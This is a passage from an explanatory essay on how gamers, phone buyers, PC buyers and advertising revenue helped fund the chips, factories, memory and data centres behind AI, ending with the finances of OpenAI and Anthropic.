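The other advantage was that researchers could get the hardware easily. Many of them played games and built their own PCs, Huang says, and some university laboratories assembled computer clusters from PC parts. A scientist could try CUDA on a card already in the office, without applying for a grant or for time on a supercomputer. Nvidia encouraged this by writing textbooks and teaching classes. In November 2009 it named the University of Tennessee a "CUDA Center of Excellence", partly for including CUDA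 in its curriculum, according to Nvidia's *2009 Press Releases* (2009). By early 2010 more than 300 universities were teaching CUDA. Programmers had also adapted widely used scientific software for GPUs. One example was AMBER, which simulates the movement of molecules. By Nvidia's measurement, it ran up to 50 times faster on a GPU than on an ordinary processor.

AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, made GPUs central to AI. In 2012 its creators, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, entered it in ImageNet, a competition in which programs identify objects in photographs. The network had about 60 million adjustable numbers and learned from 1.2 million images. Krizhevsky wrote the training program in CUDA and ran it on two GeForce GTX 580 gaming cards, which had launched at $499 each. Each card had 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so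 the researchers split the network between them. Training took five to six days.

The correct label was missing from AlexNet's top five predictions for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Better hardware was one reason, along with a very large set of labelled images and several improvements in method. The researchers had to train many versions to find out what worked, and each would have taken far longer on the ordinary processors they could afford.

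Nvidia did not build CUDA for AI. Huang told Acquired that the company had been trying to make CUDA useful for computer vision, but that most existing vision algorithms suited it badly. AlexNet's success led Nvidia to ask what else neural networks could do. By 2010, according to Nvidia, other AI researchers had been training networks on its GPUs, so it could ask existing users what they needed. The installed base of GPUs let outsiders find a use that Nvidia had not planned for.

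### When data centres overtook gaming

Gaming remained Nvidia's largest business for years after AlexNet. The table draws on Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2017 Results* and *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary*. The fiscal 2022 figures are approximate, calculated from the growth rates Nvidia reported a year later.

| Fiscal year ending in January | Gaming revenue | Data-centre revenue |
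|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $2.8 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 2017 | $4.1 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 2022 | about $12.4 billion | about $10.6 billion |
| 2023 | $9.1 billion | $15.0 billion |
| 2024 | $10.4 billion | $47.5 billion |

Four years after AlexNet, gamers were still spending almost five times as much with Nvidia as data centres were. Nvidia (2017) already credited AI with the rapid growth of its data-centre sales, but its gaming business was growing too, by 44% a year.

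Nvidia's data-centre revenue first overtook its gaming revenue in the quarter to July 2020, at $1.75 billion against $1.65 billion. Mellanox, a networking equipment maker that Nvidia had just bought, supplied over 30% of the data-centre total (Smith, 2020, *NVIDIA Reports Q2 FY2021 Earnings*). Without Mellanox, gaming would still have led. Gaming led again in the quarter to mid-2021, by about $3.0 billion to $2.4 billion, judging by growth rates from Nvidia (2022). Those rates also put data centres slightly ahead by the quarter to May 2022, before gaming sales slumped that summer. The lasting change therefore came in the first half of 2022, almost ten years after AlexNet and several months before ChatGPT's release. In 2026 Nvidia stopped reporting gaming as a separate market, according to Our World in Data's *NVIDIA's quarterly revenue by market segment* (2026).

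### Could AI hardware have come another way?

Gamers paid for much of the GPU's development, but this history doesn't show that their money was necessary for AI. Someone else might have paid for a similar chip.

A world without CUDA on gaming cards is different from a world without gamers. If Nvidia had reserved CUDA for professional products, demand from gamers would still have led to powerful parallel chips. A few researchers had run neural networks on graphics cards before CUDA existed by writing the calculations as drawing instructions, and OpenCL later offered another way to program GPUs. Progress would probably have been slower and more awkward, but a delay of more than a few years is hard to imagine.

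Without a games market, the first buyers would probably have been governments and scientific laboratories, which had bought parallel computers for decades. The concept of a programmable parallel chip did not depend on games, and university researchers had many of the necessary ideas. At Stanford, Bill Dally's group designed a stream processor called Imagine, and Ian Buck developed Brook, a language for running stream programs on graphics cards, before he joined Nvidia and worked on CUDA.

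Parallel computing companies had trouble finding enough customers. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), Huang says there were perhaps 10 to 30 such companies about 30 years ago and only Nvidia survived. He credits Nvidia's decision to work alongside ordinary processors rather than try to replace them. That may be right, but Nvidia also had millions of consumers to sell to. Even generously funded government projects sometimes depended on game hardware. Roadrunner, the US government supercomputer that in 2008 became the first to sustain a thousand trillion calculations a second, used a chip that IBM had adapted from the PlayStation 3's processor.

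A small market would have made each chip expensive. Suppose a company selling only to scientists needed only a quarter of Nvidia's fiscal 2010 research budget, about $230 million a year. If it sold 50,000 accelerators a year, research would add $4,600 to the price of each, more than nine times the launch price of one of Krizhevsky's cards. The same budget spread over ten million gaming cards would add $23 to each. These sales figures are illustrative, but they suggest that scientific accelerators could have existed without gamers but would have been too expensive for most students.

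Google is a stronger candidate for developing AI hardware without games, because it could both pay for a chip and use it. But it began designing the TPU in 2013, after GPUs had helped show what neural networks could do, so the TPU didn't arise independently of games. Google's earlier work is better evidence that an organisation able to spare a thousand computers could train large neural networks without gaming hardware. In 2012 its researchers trained a network with about a billion connections on 1,000 machines with ordinary processors. A year later, a Stanford group led by Andrew Ng trained a network of similar size on three machines with GPUs.

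The likely delay without GPUs depends on the buyer's budget. If GPUs offered k times as much computing per dollar as ordinary processors, the processors would need ln(k)/ln(1 + g) years to match the GPUs' original computing per dollar, where g is the processors' yearly improvement. For a tenfold advantage, the wait is about six years if processors improve by 48% a year, as they did in the early 2000s, and about 30 years if they improve by 8%, the rate for 2008–2013. A student with a fixed budget might have faced such a wait, but Google could have avoided it by buying ten times as many processors.

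Google would not have tolerated slow processors for 30 years either, since its own demand was large enough to justify designing a specialised chip. It might have been harder to convince someone that neural networks were worth designing one for. AlexNet provided some of the evidence for the price of two gaming cards, and fewer people would have been looking for such evidence without cheap hardware.

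A delay of three to ten years seems plausible, though nobody can test the estimate. The delay would have been closer to three years if Google's experiments on ordinary processors had been persuasive enough, and closer to ten if the field had needed many more academic trials first. Computing would also have cost more in the early years, and a few companies and government laboratories would have done more of the research.

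All these alternatives assume that a foundry could manufacture the chip. In fiscal 2010 Nvidia had to ration its newest GPUs among customers because its suppliers had too little 40-nanometre capacity and were struggling with yields. A supercomputer designer or Google would have needed the same kind of factory, and gamers were only some of the people paying for such factories.

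## How phones and computers paid for advanced factories and memory

Nvidia shared TSMC's 40-nanometre lines with many other companies, and over the next decade phone chips brought in more of TSMC's revenue than any other product. In 2014 communications chips, most of them for phones, made up 59% of its revenue and computer chips 10%, according to TSMC's *Market/Business Summary*. TSMC later changed its categories to smartphones and "high-performance computing". The figures for 2019 and 2020 come from TSMC's *Q4 2019 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2020) and *Q4 2020 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2021), and those in the last two rows come from TSMC (2024).

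| Year | Smartphones | High-performance computing | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 59% (all communications) | 10% (computers only) | about $9.5 billion |
| 2019 | 49% | 30% | $14.9 billion |
| 2020 | 48% | 33% | $17.2 billion |
| 2022 | 39% | 41% | $36.3 billion |
| 2023 | 38% | 43% | $30.5 billion |

TSMC's high-performance computing category is much broader than AI and includes PCs, tablets and game consoles, along with servers and base stations. Households therefore paid for more of TSMC's output than the smartphone column shows. The AI boom can't explain why computing overtook phones in 2022, because ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year.

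In 2022, TSMC received about $30 billion in revenue from phones and $31 billion from computing. Its capital spending that year was larger than either amount, so by then neither market could have paid for the new fabs alone.

Companies build fabs for the customers they expect later, so in 2021 phone buyers were helping to pay for fabs that TSMC was building increasingly for other buyers. In January of that year, phones still brought in almost half of TSMC's revenue, but the company already expected computing to contribute more to its growth than any other group of products. It planned to spend $25 billion to $28 billion that year, and TSMC's *2021 Business Overview* puts the final figure at $30 billion.

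### Apple's order for 20-nanometre chips

The first iPhone, released in 2007, had a Samsung processor. Samsung soon began selling its own smartphones, and Apple looked for a manufacturer that wasn't also a competitor. In Fortune's *How TSMC convinced Apple it would be a trustworthy partner* (2023), a former TSMC lawyer recalls that Terry Gou, whose company Foxconn assembled iPhones, suggested that Apple and TSMC talk. Gou was a cousin of TSMC founder Morris Chang's wife. In late 2010 he brought the Apple executive Jeff Williams to dinner at Chang's home in Taipei.

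Chang described what followed in a 2025 interview with Acquired. Williams offered TSMC a gross margin of 40%, when the company was earning 45% and Chang was trying to reach 50%. Williams also wanted the chips made on a 20-nanometre process. TSMC had planned to go straight from 28 nanometres to 16 and didn't have enough researchers to develop two nodes at once, so accepting the order meant delaying the 16-nanometre node.

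The order also required far more money than TSMC had set aside. Williams suggested cancelling the dividend, but Chang thought that about a third of TSMC's shareholders cared a great deal about it and that the share price would collapse without it. TSMC issued bonds instead, and agreed to make only half the volume Apple had asked for.

In early 2011 Apple paused the talks for two months because Intel had approached it. Chang says Tim Cook, who became Apple's chief executive later that year, then told him not to worry because Intel "just does not know how to be a foundry". SemiAnalysis's *Apple-TSMC* (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports instead that Intel's chief executive turned Apple down because he didn't believe the volume would justify the low margin.

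TSMC invested $9 billion and had 6,000 people working around the clock to get a fab in Tainan running in 11 months, Williams said at a TSMC anniversary event covered by Taipei Times (2017). Kundojjala and colleagues calculate that TSMC's capital spending averaged $2.4 billion a year between 2005 and 2009, so this project cost nearly four years of spending at that rate. High-volume production began in mid-2014. By the last quarter of that year, the 20-nanometre node supplied 21% of revenue, the fastest start of any TSMC node to that point, according to the company's *Letter to Shareholders*. Communications chips reached 65% of revenue that quarter, according to Statementdog's transcript, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2014 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

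TSMC had counted on converting 80% to 90% of the new equipment to 16 nanometres for Apple's next processor. Then Chang learned that Apple had placed its first orders for that generation with Samsung. Chang says Samsung could get ahead of TSMC on this node because it had lost Apple's 20-nanometre business. Williams travelled to Taiwan and promised that Apple would buy from TSMC as soon as it was ready, which was about half a year later. Chang recalls that most of Apple's orders for the node still came to TSMC, while Kundojjala and colleagues put Samsung's share in 2015 at more than 60%. In either case, TSMC had borrowed to build capacity for a customer that could buy its next processor elsewhere.

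Williams said in 2017 that Apple had decided to buy all the processors for its new iPhones and iPads from TSMC, and that the two companies had shipped more than half a billion chips together. MacRumors' *Apple's Jeff Williams Speaks About Artificial Intelligence and More* (2017) quotes him explaining that this was hard on TSMC because Apple wanted the newest technology in volumes that manufacturers normally reach only with established technology.

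Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that Apple's yearly spending at TSMC rose from $2 billion in 2014 to $24 billion in 2025. By their count, Apple took more than half of each new node from 20 nanometres onwards, and by the early 2020s TSMC knew its orders three years ahead. A new iPhone every autumn gave TSMC a deadline and a predictable volume of orders. Kundojjala and colleagues conclude that TSMC couldn't have afforded its pace of research without the iPhone.

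That probably gives Apple too much credit, at least for the early years. By their own figures, Apple accounted for about 9% of TSMC's revenue in 2014, while other communications customers, such as the chip designers Qualcomm and MediaTek, accounted for more than five times as much. Chang told Acquired that TSMC had raised its capital spending for 28 nanometres without including Apple in its plans. By 2011 it was budgeting $7.8 billion and expecting a wave of new tablets, according to SEMI's *TSMC more upbeat on sales, chip market outlook for 2011*. Demand for mobile devices as a whole probably paid for much of TSMC's expansion. Apple was unusual because it was willing to fill a new fab from the first months of a node, when most customers preferred to wait.

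### Why phone chips go first

Phone chips can use a young process because they are small. Dust and faults in the process leave defects scattered over a wafer, and one in the wrong place can ruin a chip. In the simplest model, the share of chips without a defect is

Y = e^(−AD)

where A is the area of the chip in square centimetres and D is the average number of defects per square centimetre. A phone processor measures about 1 square centimetre and a large AI accelerator about 8. A standard wafer has room for roughly 640 of the first or 65 of the second. If D falls from 0.5 to 0.1 as engineers improve the process, the number of perfect chips changes as follows:

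| Defects per square centimetre | Phone processors per wafer | Large accelerators per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 388 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 579 | 29 |

The phone company gets one and a half times as many chips from the mature process, while the accelerator company gets about 24 times as many. Foundries usually charge by the wafer, so their customers bear much of the cost of defects. These figures exaggerate the accelerator company's problem, because designers build in spare circuits so they can switch off faulty ones. Nvidia's H100 has 144 processing blocks, for example, and the standard version uses 132 of them. Designers of very large chips still have a strong reason to let other companies use a new process first.

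Phones also give the engineers more wafers to learn from. At the mature defect rate, processors for 200 million phones take about 345,000 wafers, compared with about 34,000 for a million accelerators.

The table shows the resulting delay by comparing the launch dates of Apple's first phone processor on each node and Nvidia's first data-centre accelerator on the same node or a refined version of it.

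| Node | Apple phone processor | Nvidia accelerator | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | A9, September 2015 | P100, mid-2016 | about nine months |
| 7 nm | A12, September 2018 | A100, May 2020 | 20 months |
| 5 nm | A14, October 2020 | H100, October 2022 | two years |
| 3 nm | A17 Pro, September 2023 | Rubin, 2026 | nearly three years |

Nvidia's accelerators skipped the 20- and 10-nanometre nodes. They still benefited from the 20-nanometre work, since TSMC says its success there laid the groundwork for the 16-nanometre node that the P100 used.

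Other companies have adopted new manufacturing processes sooner than Nvidia. AMD announced a 7-nanometre data-centre GPU in November 2018, two months after Apple's A12 phone chip. In 2019 Huawei used an improved 7-nanometre process for an AI accelerator and a phone processor at almost the same time. Phone chips supplied most of the early volume, but a company willing to accept low yields or design around them could also use a new process early.

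Phones' contribution to AI hardware is less clear in packaging. Kundojjala and colleagues credit Apple with funding InFO, a thin package that TSMC introduced for iPhone processors in 2016, and with creating the packaging industry that AI accelerators now rely on. But accelerators mostly use a different TSMC method, CoWoS, which places the processor and its memory side by side on a slice of silicon. TSMC was already extending CoWoS from programmable chips to networking and high-performance computing in 2014. Apple's orders may have strengthened TSMC's packaging business, but CoWoS didn't start with them.

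### The order at 2 nanometres

AI chips used to move to a new process years after phone chips, but that gap is shrinking at 2 nanometres. TSMC reported its first revenue from the node in the second quarter of 2026, though it was only 3% of the total, according to Li (2026), in *TSMC 2Q26 profit surges 77% to a record on AI demand*. The products already included AMD's MI450, an AI accelerator, which 虎嗅网's *没等来“吊炸天”，“还凑合” 台积电扛不起AI 大叙事了？* (2026) gives as an example of a 2-nanometre chip. According to the same article, the main customers' AI chips had by then nearly all moved to 3 nanometres. AMD is therefore a node ahead of Nvidia, and one of the first users of a process that hasn't been debugged through years of making phone chips.

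AMD can do this partly because it builds accelerators from chiplets, small pieces of silicon that it tests separately and joins in one package. With 0.5 defects per square centimetre, about 2% of 8-square-centimetre chips would be perfect, but 61% of 1-square-centimetre chiplets would work. AMD can throw away the bad chiplets and assemble the rest. Packaging chiplets and moving data between them adds costs, but using them removes much of the phone chip's advantage.

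Early production is still expensive. In the third quarter, the 2-nanometre node's share of wafer revenue rose to 8%, while TSMC's gross margin fell from 67.7% to 66.4%. *台積財報速評》Q3優於財測！2奈米占比衝8% 毛利率下滑有原因* (蘇, 2026) quotes an analyst who attributes the fall mainly to the new process, and *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) also attributes it to 2-nanometre shipments. TSMC can easily absorb a drop of 1.3 percentage points. The 3-nanometre node, whose main customer at first was Apple, also lowered TSMC's margin, and together with underused fabs contributed to its fall from 59.6% in 2022 to 54.4% in 2023.

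Phone chips are still among the first products made on TSMC's newest processes. In January 2026 Kundojjala and colleagues forecast that Apple would take 48% of TSMC's 2-nanometre family, its first share below half in a decade, but 67% of the following node, A14. The 2-nanometre family includes A16, which delivers power through the back of the chip. TSMC designed A16 for high-performance computing, and Kundojjala and colleagues expect phones to skip it. If phones do skip it, AI companies will have to pay for A16's difficult early months themselves, although they will benefit from much of what TSMC learned by making phone chips on the basic 2-nanometre process.

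### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

Every node from 5 nanometres down relies on extreme ultraviolet lithography, or EUV. A lithography machine projects a pattern from a mask onto the wafer, and a shorter wavelength of light can print finer lines. Older machines use 193-nanometre light. From the 20-nanometre node onwards, TSMC had to split the finest patterns between two or more exposures, which added steps and chances for error. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so one exposure can replace several. But air and glass absorb EUV light, so ASML's machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. They make the light by hitting tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin with a laser every second.

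Governments and chipmakers shared the cost of early EUV research. US national laboratories studied EUV in the 1990s, and from 1997 a group of companies led by Intel paid for further work at the labs. By 2012 ASML had early machines, but their light was much too weak for mass production, so ASML asked its largest customers for help.

In July 2012, ASML announced that Intel would buy shares in ASML and contribute to its research over five years. TSMC joined the programme in early August, and Samsung became the final participant later that month (ASML, 2012).

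| Company | Research funding | Shares in ASML |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | €829 million | 15% for about €2.5 billion |
| TSMC | €276 million | 5% for €838 million |
| Samsung | €276 million | 3% for €503 million |

The whole investment came to more than €5 billion, but at most about €830 million of it was for EUV. ASML returned all the money from the share sale to its other shareholders, which left €1.38 billion for research. Intel assigned €553 million of its research contribution to machines for 450-millimetre wafers, a larger size that the industry later abandoned. ASML says it spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years, so its customers directly covered perhaps a seventh of the cost.

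They paid for much of the rest indirectly by buying ASML's older machines. Intel also committed to advance orders for development and production tools, so ASML had a buyer before it had a machine ready for factory use.

Chipmakers' revenue came mostly from ordinary electronics. PC chips brought in nearly two-thirds of Intel's revenue in 2012, and server chips about a fifth. Businesses bought many of the PCs, so the money didn't all come from households. Samsung sold phones, televisions and memory, and TSMC's largest market was phones. AI accelerators contributed almost nothing, since Nvidia's data-centre business was still tiny.

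TSMC began volume production of N7+, the improved 7-nanometre process that Huawei used, in the second quarter of 2019 (TSMC, 2019). N7+ needs EUV for no more than four layers of a chip (Shilov, 2019, *TSMC*), while the 5-nanometre node uses it extensively. TSMC raised its 2019 capital budget by $4 billion, mostly for the 5-nanometre node, because it expected strong demand from 5G phones and high-performance computing. According to S&P Global, it began selling 5-nanometre chips in the September quarter of 2020, and they supplied 20% of its revenue by the end of the year. Nvidia's A100, launched in May 2020, still used a 7-nanometre process without EUV. Nvidia's first data-centre accelerator to depend on EUV was the H100, which came two years after the first 5-nanometre iPhone.

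### From PC memory to HBM

Computer buyers paid for memory factories in much the same way. A DRAM chip has billions of cells, each with a tiny capacitor that stores one bit as a charge and a transistor that controls access. Intel's first successful DRAM chip, in 1970, went into large computers. The PC then created a mass market, and by the 1990s PCs were using most of the world's DRAM.

Industry standards let a PC maker replace one company's memory with another's, so memory manufacturers compete mainly on price. Each new node fits more bits on a wafer, and a company that falls behind soon has higher costs than its rivals. About 20 companies made DRAM in the mid-1990s, but SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron now make most of it.

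Phones became the second mass market for DRAM. They use a low-power version that manufacturers build from the same basic cell, and by the mid-2010s phones were using more DRAM than PCs. Cloud companies were also buying a growing share for their servers, so data centres were helping to pay for memory fabs well before the AI boom.

Manufacturers developed HBM for graphics cards. Around 2008, AMD's engineers saw that the processors on these cards would soon need data faster than ordinary graphics memory could supply it without using too much power. AMD and SK Hynix stacked four layers of DRAM, connected them vertically through the silicon and placed the stack right beside the processor, where there was room for many more wires. A first-generation HBM stack had 1,024 data connections, each carrying a billion bits a second, for a total of 128 gigabytes a second. A typical graphics memory chip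 of the time had 32 connections, each seven times as fast, for a total of 28 gigabytes a second.

The first product with HBM was AMD's Radeon R9 Fury X, a $649 gaming card released in June 2015 with 4 gigabytes of the memory. Nvidia's P100 accelerator followed a year later with 16 gigabytes. HBM was too expensive for most gamers, and gaming cards largely went back to ordinary graphics memory. Data-centre customers probably paid for most of HBM's later development.

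PC and phone buyers contributed more through the DRAM inside HBM stacks. Manufacturers use the same kind of cell, the same nodes and mostly the same machines for HBM as for other DRAM. For HBM, they then add vertical connections, thin the wafers and bond the layers together. A new node often reaches ordinary products first. Micron sent the first samples from its 1-beta node to phone makers in November 2022 and began volume production of HBM on it in February 2024. SK Hynix also used its equivalent node for ordinary computer memory before HBM.

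Stacking gives HBM makers a good reason to wait for a reliable process. Each stack on Nvidia's B300 has 12 layers, and one bad layer can ruin it. If each layer has a 95% chance of working after assembly, only 54% of stacks will work, but at 99% the figure rises to 89%. Manufacturers remove many bad layers by testing them before bonding, but they can't catch every fault. HBM also benefits from experience with other products on the same node, which Irwin and Klenow didn't measure in their study of DRAM generations.

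Because they share fabs, HBM also competes for wafers with the ordinary memory that paid for those fabs. Micron estimated in 2024 that HBM takes about three times as many wafers as standard PC and server memory to produce the same number of bits. A company that moves 9% of its wafers to HBM therefore loses 9% of its possible output of ordinary memory and gets only about a third as many bits back as HBM, which helps explain the memory shortage of 2026. If phone and PC sales collapsed, manufacturers could move still more wafers to HBM, but only as fast as they could install the equipment to stack the memory chips.

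## How consumer spending reaches AI through internet companies

Households also help pay for AI chips indirectly, through the fees that internet companies charge sellers for advertising and online shopping. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, at more than $700 billion in 2026. Advertising and retail can no longer pay for all of it, so business customers, lenders and shareholders are covering a growing share.

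### From a shoe sale to a data centre

Google sells search advertising by auction and charges the advertiser when someone clicks. Suppose a shoe company earns $40 on each pair before advertising, and one click in 50 leads to a sale. A click is then worth at most 80 cents to the company. If households become more careful and only one click in 60 leads to a sale, the value falls to 67 cents, and every shoe seller has a reason to bid less. If people also click 5% less often, Google's income from these advertisements and the shoe company's sales through them both fall by about 21%.

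Google's paid clicks and the average price of a click both kept rising in the third quarter of 2026, by 8% and 4% respectively, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Together, these increases account for the 12% growth in search revenue, to $63.4 billion, described in *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (Xinhua, 2026).

In one quarter, Google Services, the division that includes Search and YouTube, made an operating profit of $39.2 billion on revenue of $96.3 billion, or about 41 cents per dollar. But Rijo (2026) calculates in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet's capital spending that quarter exceeded the division's operating profit by $12.2 billion.

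Meta relies on advertising even more. Advertising brought in $63.1 billion of its $64.6 billion in revenue in the same quarter, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Meta (2026) announced Muse Wonder, which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, calls the company's first frontier model. Advertisers trying to reach Facebook and Instagram users have therefore helped finance a frontier model directly, whether or not anyone pays to use it.

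### Amazon and Microsoft

Amazon earns money from households through its shops and from businesses through its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The shops have far higher sales, but AWS is more profitable. Amazon (2026) reports that in the third quarter AWS made $17.8 billion of operating profit on sales of $46.0 billion, while the two retail divisions made $10.3 billion on sales of $156 billion.

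Much of the retail profit probably comes from advertising too. Sellers pay Amazon to show their products higher in its search results. Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) puts Amazon's advertising revenue at $19.6 billion. If Amazon keeps more than 52 cents of each advertising dollar as profit, the rest of its retail business loses money.

Microsoft depends least on households. Its *Devices and Consumer* division brought in $15.5 billion of its $92.3 billion revenue in the quarter to September 2026, according to its *FY27 Q1*. Revenue from Windows licences for new PCs and from Microsoft's own devices fell by 22%, but the company's operating profit rose by 21% as businesses bought more cloud computing.

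By a rough estimate from these figures, 54% of the four companies' operating profit in the quarter came from consumer demand, direct or indirect. Google Services, Meta (before a large legal charge) and Amazon's retail divisions together earned about $72 billion. Microsoft's consumer products add about $8 billion if they are as profitable as the rest of the company. That makes $80 billion out of $147 billion, before some central costs at Alphabet. The estimate is probably a little high, since some advertisers are targeting other businesses. Most of the remaining profit comes from cloud computing and business software. Google Cloud's operating profit rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion in a year.

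### What current income covers

Operating cash flow is the money a company's business brings in after running costs and taxes, but before capital spending. Dividing it by capital spending shows how much of that spending the company could pay for without drawing on savings or raising money from investors.

| Company and period | Operating cash flow | Capital spending | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
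| Alphabet, January–September 2026 | $127.1 billion | $132.0 billion | 96% |
| Alphabet, July–September 2026 | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | 82% |
| Amazon, year to September 2026 | $168.3 billion | $210.7 billion | 80% |
| Meta, July–September 2026 | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | 94% |
| Microsoft, July–September 2026 | $58 billion | $45.2 billion | 128% |

Amazon's capital spending and Meta's operating cash flow are calculated from the free cash flow each company reported, which is roughly operating cash flow minus capital spending. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings* gives Microsoft's cash flow, and Herrera gives its capital spending.

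The gap opened because spending on AI grew quickly, not because advertising declined. Amazon plans capital spending of $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Alphabet's third-quarter capital spending more than doubled from a year earlier. Alphabet also put $11 billion into inventory in nine months, while it was starting to sell complete systems built around its TPU chips. The inventory spending reduced operating cash flow, so the table slightly understates what Alphabet's older businesses contributed.

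Alphabet raised about $147 billion from investors in the first nine months of 2026, more than its operating cash flow over the same period. Alphabet (2026) reports that it borrowed $56.2 billion and sold $49.6 billion of ordinary and preferred shares in the first half. Rijo reports another $28.7 billion of debt and $12.4 billion of shares in the third quarter. The total was more than Alphabet needed to cover the gap in capital spending. In the first half it also bought companies for $33.7 billion, put $22.1 billion into investments that don't trade on a market, and added $25.2 billion to its cash. Alphabet doesn't assign particular dollars to particular uses, so it isn't possible to tell whether borrowed money paid for a data centre or an acquisition.

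Amazon had to draw $42.4 billion from savings or investors over the year, and Meta had to draw $2.1 billion in the latest quarter. Both had already begun to borrow heavily. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, and Amazon sold $15 billion the next month. Microsoft needed no new debt to cover its capital spending, and it paid shareholders $10.2 billion through dividends and share buybacks.

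Capital spending leaves out some of what the companies have promised to pay. In July, Microsoft forecast lower spending partly because it had changed how it accounts for long data-centre leases, though its plans had not changed, according to The Star's *Microsoft sees strong cash flow, lower capex* (2026). Rijo reports that Alphabet has signed $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases that have yet to start, on top of $924.4 billion of purchase commitments for items such as chips, servers and electricity. At the end of June, Alphabet also owed $29.1 billion for property and equipment it had already received, up from $10.6 billion a year earlier.

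Other companies also borrow to build data centres for the hyperscalers. In October 2025, Meta formed a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl, an investment firm, to finance a $27 billion data centre in Louisiana. The funds own 80% of the venture, and Meta rents the building. This arrangement keeps much of the debt off Meta's accounts, although Meta guaranteed part of the site's value in case it leaves early.

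Investors may become less willing to supply this money. Shares in Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell when the companies reported third-quarter results, partly because of how much cash they were using.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and owe

OpenAI began as mainly a consumer business. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in late 2024 that consumer subscriptions brought in about three-quarters of its revenue, and in January 2026 that businesses accounted for about 40%. Its business sales doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026), so businesses may now provide half or more of its revenue. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. If advertising grows, the company will depend on household spending in the same way Google does.

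OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). It passed $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The latest annualised figure, which scales a recent period's revenue up to a full year, is $50 billion. Earlier reports put it about $20 billion higher, according to Mills's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026).

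OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was about $10.9 billion, so customers covered slightly less than half of its costs. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put its computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. Three months later, OpenAI reportedly told investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. Even this lower figure averages about $120 billion a year, well over twice OpenAI's annualised revenue.

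Anthropic earned about 80% of its 2025 revenue from businesses, including software developers who pay for each use of its models. It also sells consumer subscriptions, but has said it will keep Claude free of advertising. Its finances are much stronger than OpenAI's. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its stock-market filing, Anthropic had spent little of the money it had raised from investors and still held $131 billion. It had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

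The size of Anthropic's computing commitments is less clear. Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion, while *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives a headline figure of $441 billion. The two totals probably count different contracts. Anthropic's revenue was $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or $44 billion annualised, so the commitments equal between 10 and 18 years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic expects its revenue to grow enough to cover them, but its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. According to Herrera, Anthropic must pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion between November 2026 and May 2033 whether or not it uses the computing.

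### When sellers finance their buyers

Chip and cloud companies have invested heavily in the AI developers that buy from them. Suppose a cloud company buys $5 billion of a developer's shares, and the developer spends the money on that company's cloud computing, which costs $3 billion to provide. The cloud company reports $5 billion of revenue and a $2 billion profit. It doesn't count the share purchase as an expense, because it now owns part of the developer. But no outside customer has paid anything yet, and the cloud company has $3 billion less cash.

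In a November 2025 deal, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion. Anthropic in turn committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, which would run on Nvidia's chips. In February 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment, including $30 billion from Nvidia and up to $50 billion from Amazon, which rents computing to OpenAI. Some of Amazon's investment was subject to conditions. These two suppliers accounted for nearly three-quarters of the announced total.

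The money isn't necessarily going in a circle. Anthropic has spent little of its investors' money, so its customers must have paid for most of the computing it has used. The concern is more serious for OpenAI, because investors cover about half its costs and some of its largest investors are also its suppliers. Supplier financing can also make commercial sense, because a cloud company knows how much computing its customers are using and may be better able than a bank to judge whether they will grow.

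However, these investments make suppliers and buyers likely to run into trouble together. If a developer fails, its cloud provider loses both a customer and the value of its stake in the developer, and may be left with a data centre that few others want to rent. In January 2026 Microsoft said that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion backlog, the value of signed contracts it had yet to fulfil.

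Google is exposed through guarantees as well as shares. Rijo reports that Google has made $98.5 billion of guarantees and similar promises to support other companies' data centres and power equipment, so it may have to pay if the tenants can't. Alphabet's backlog also includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture that Google partly owns.

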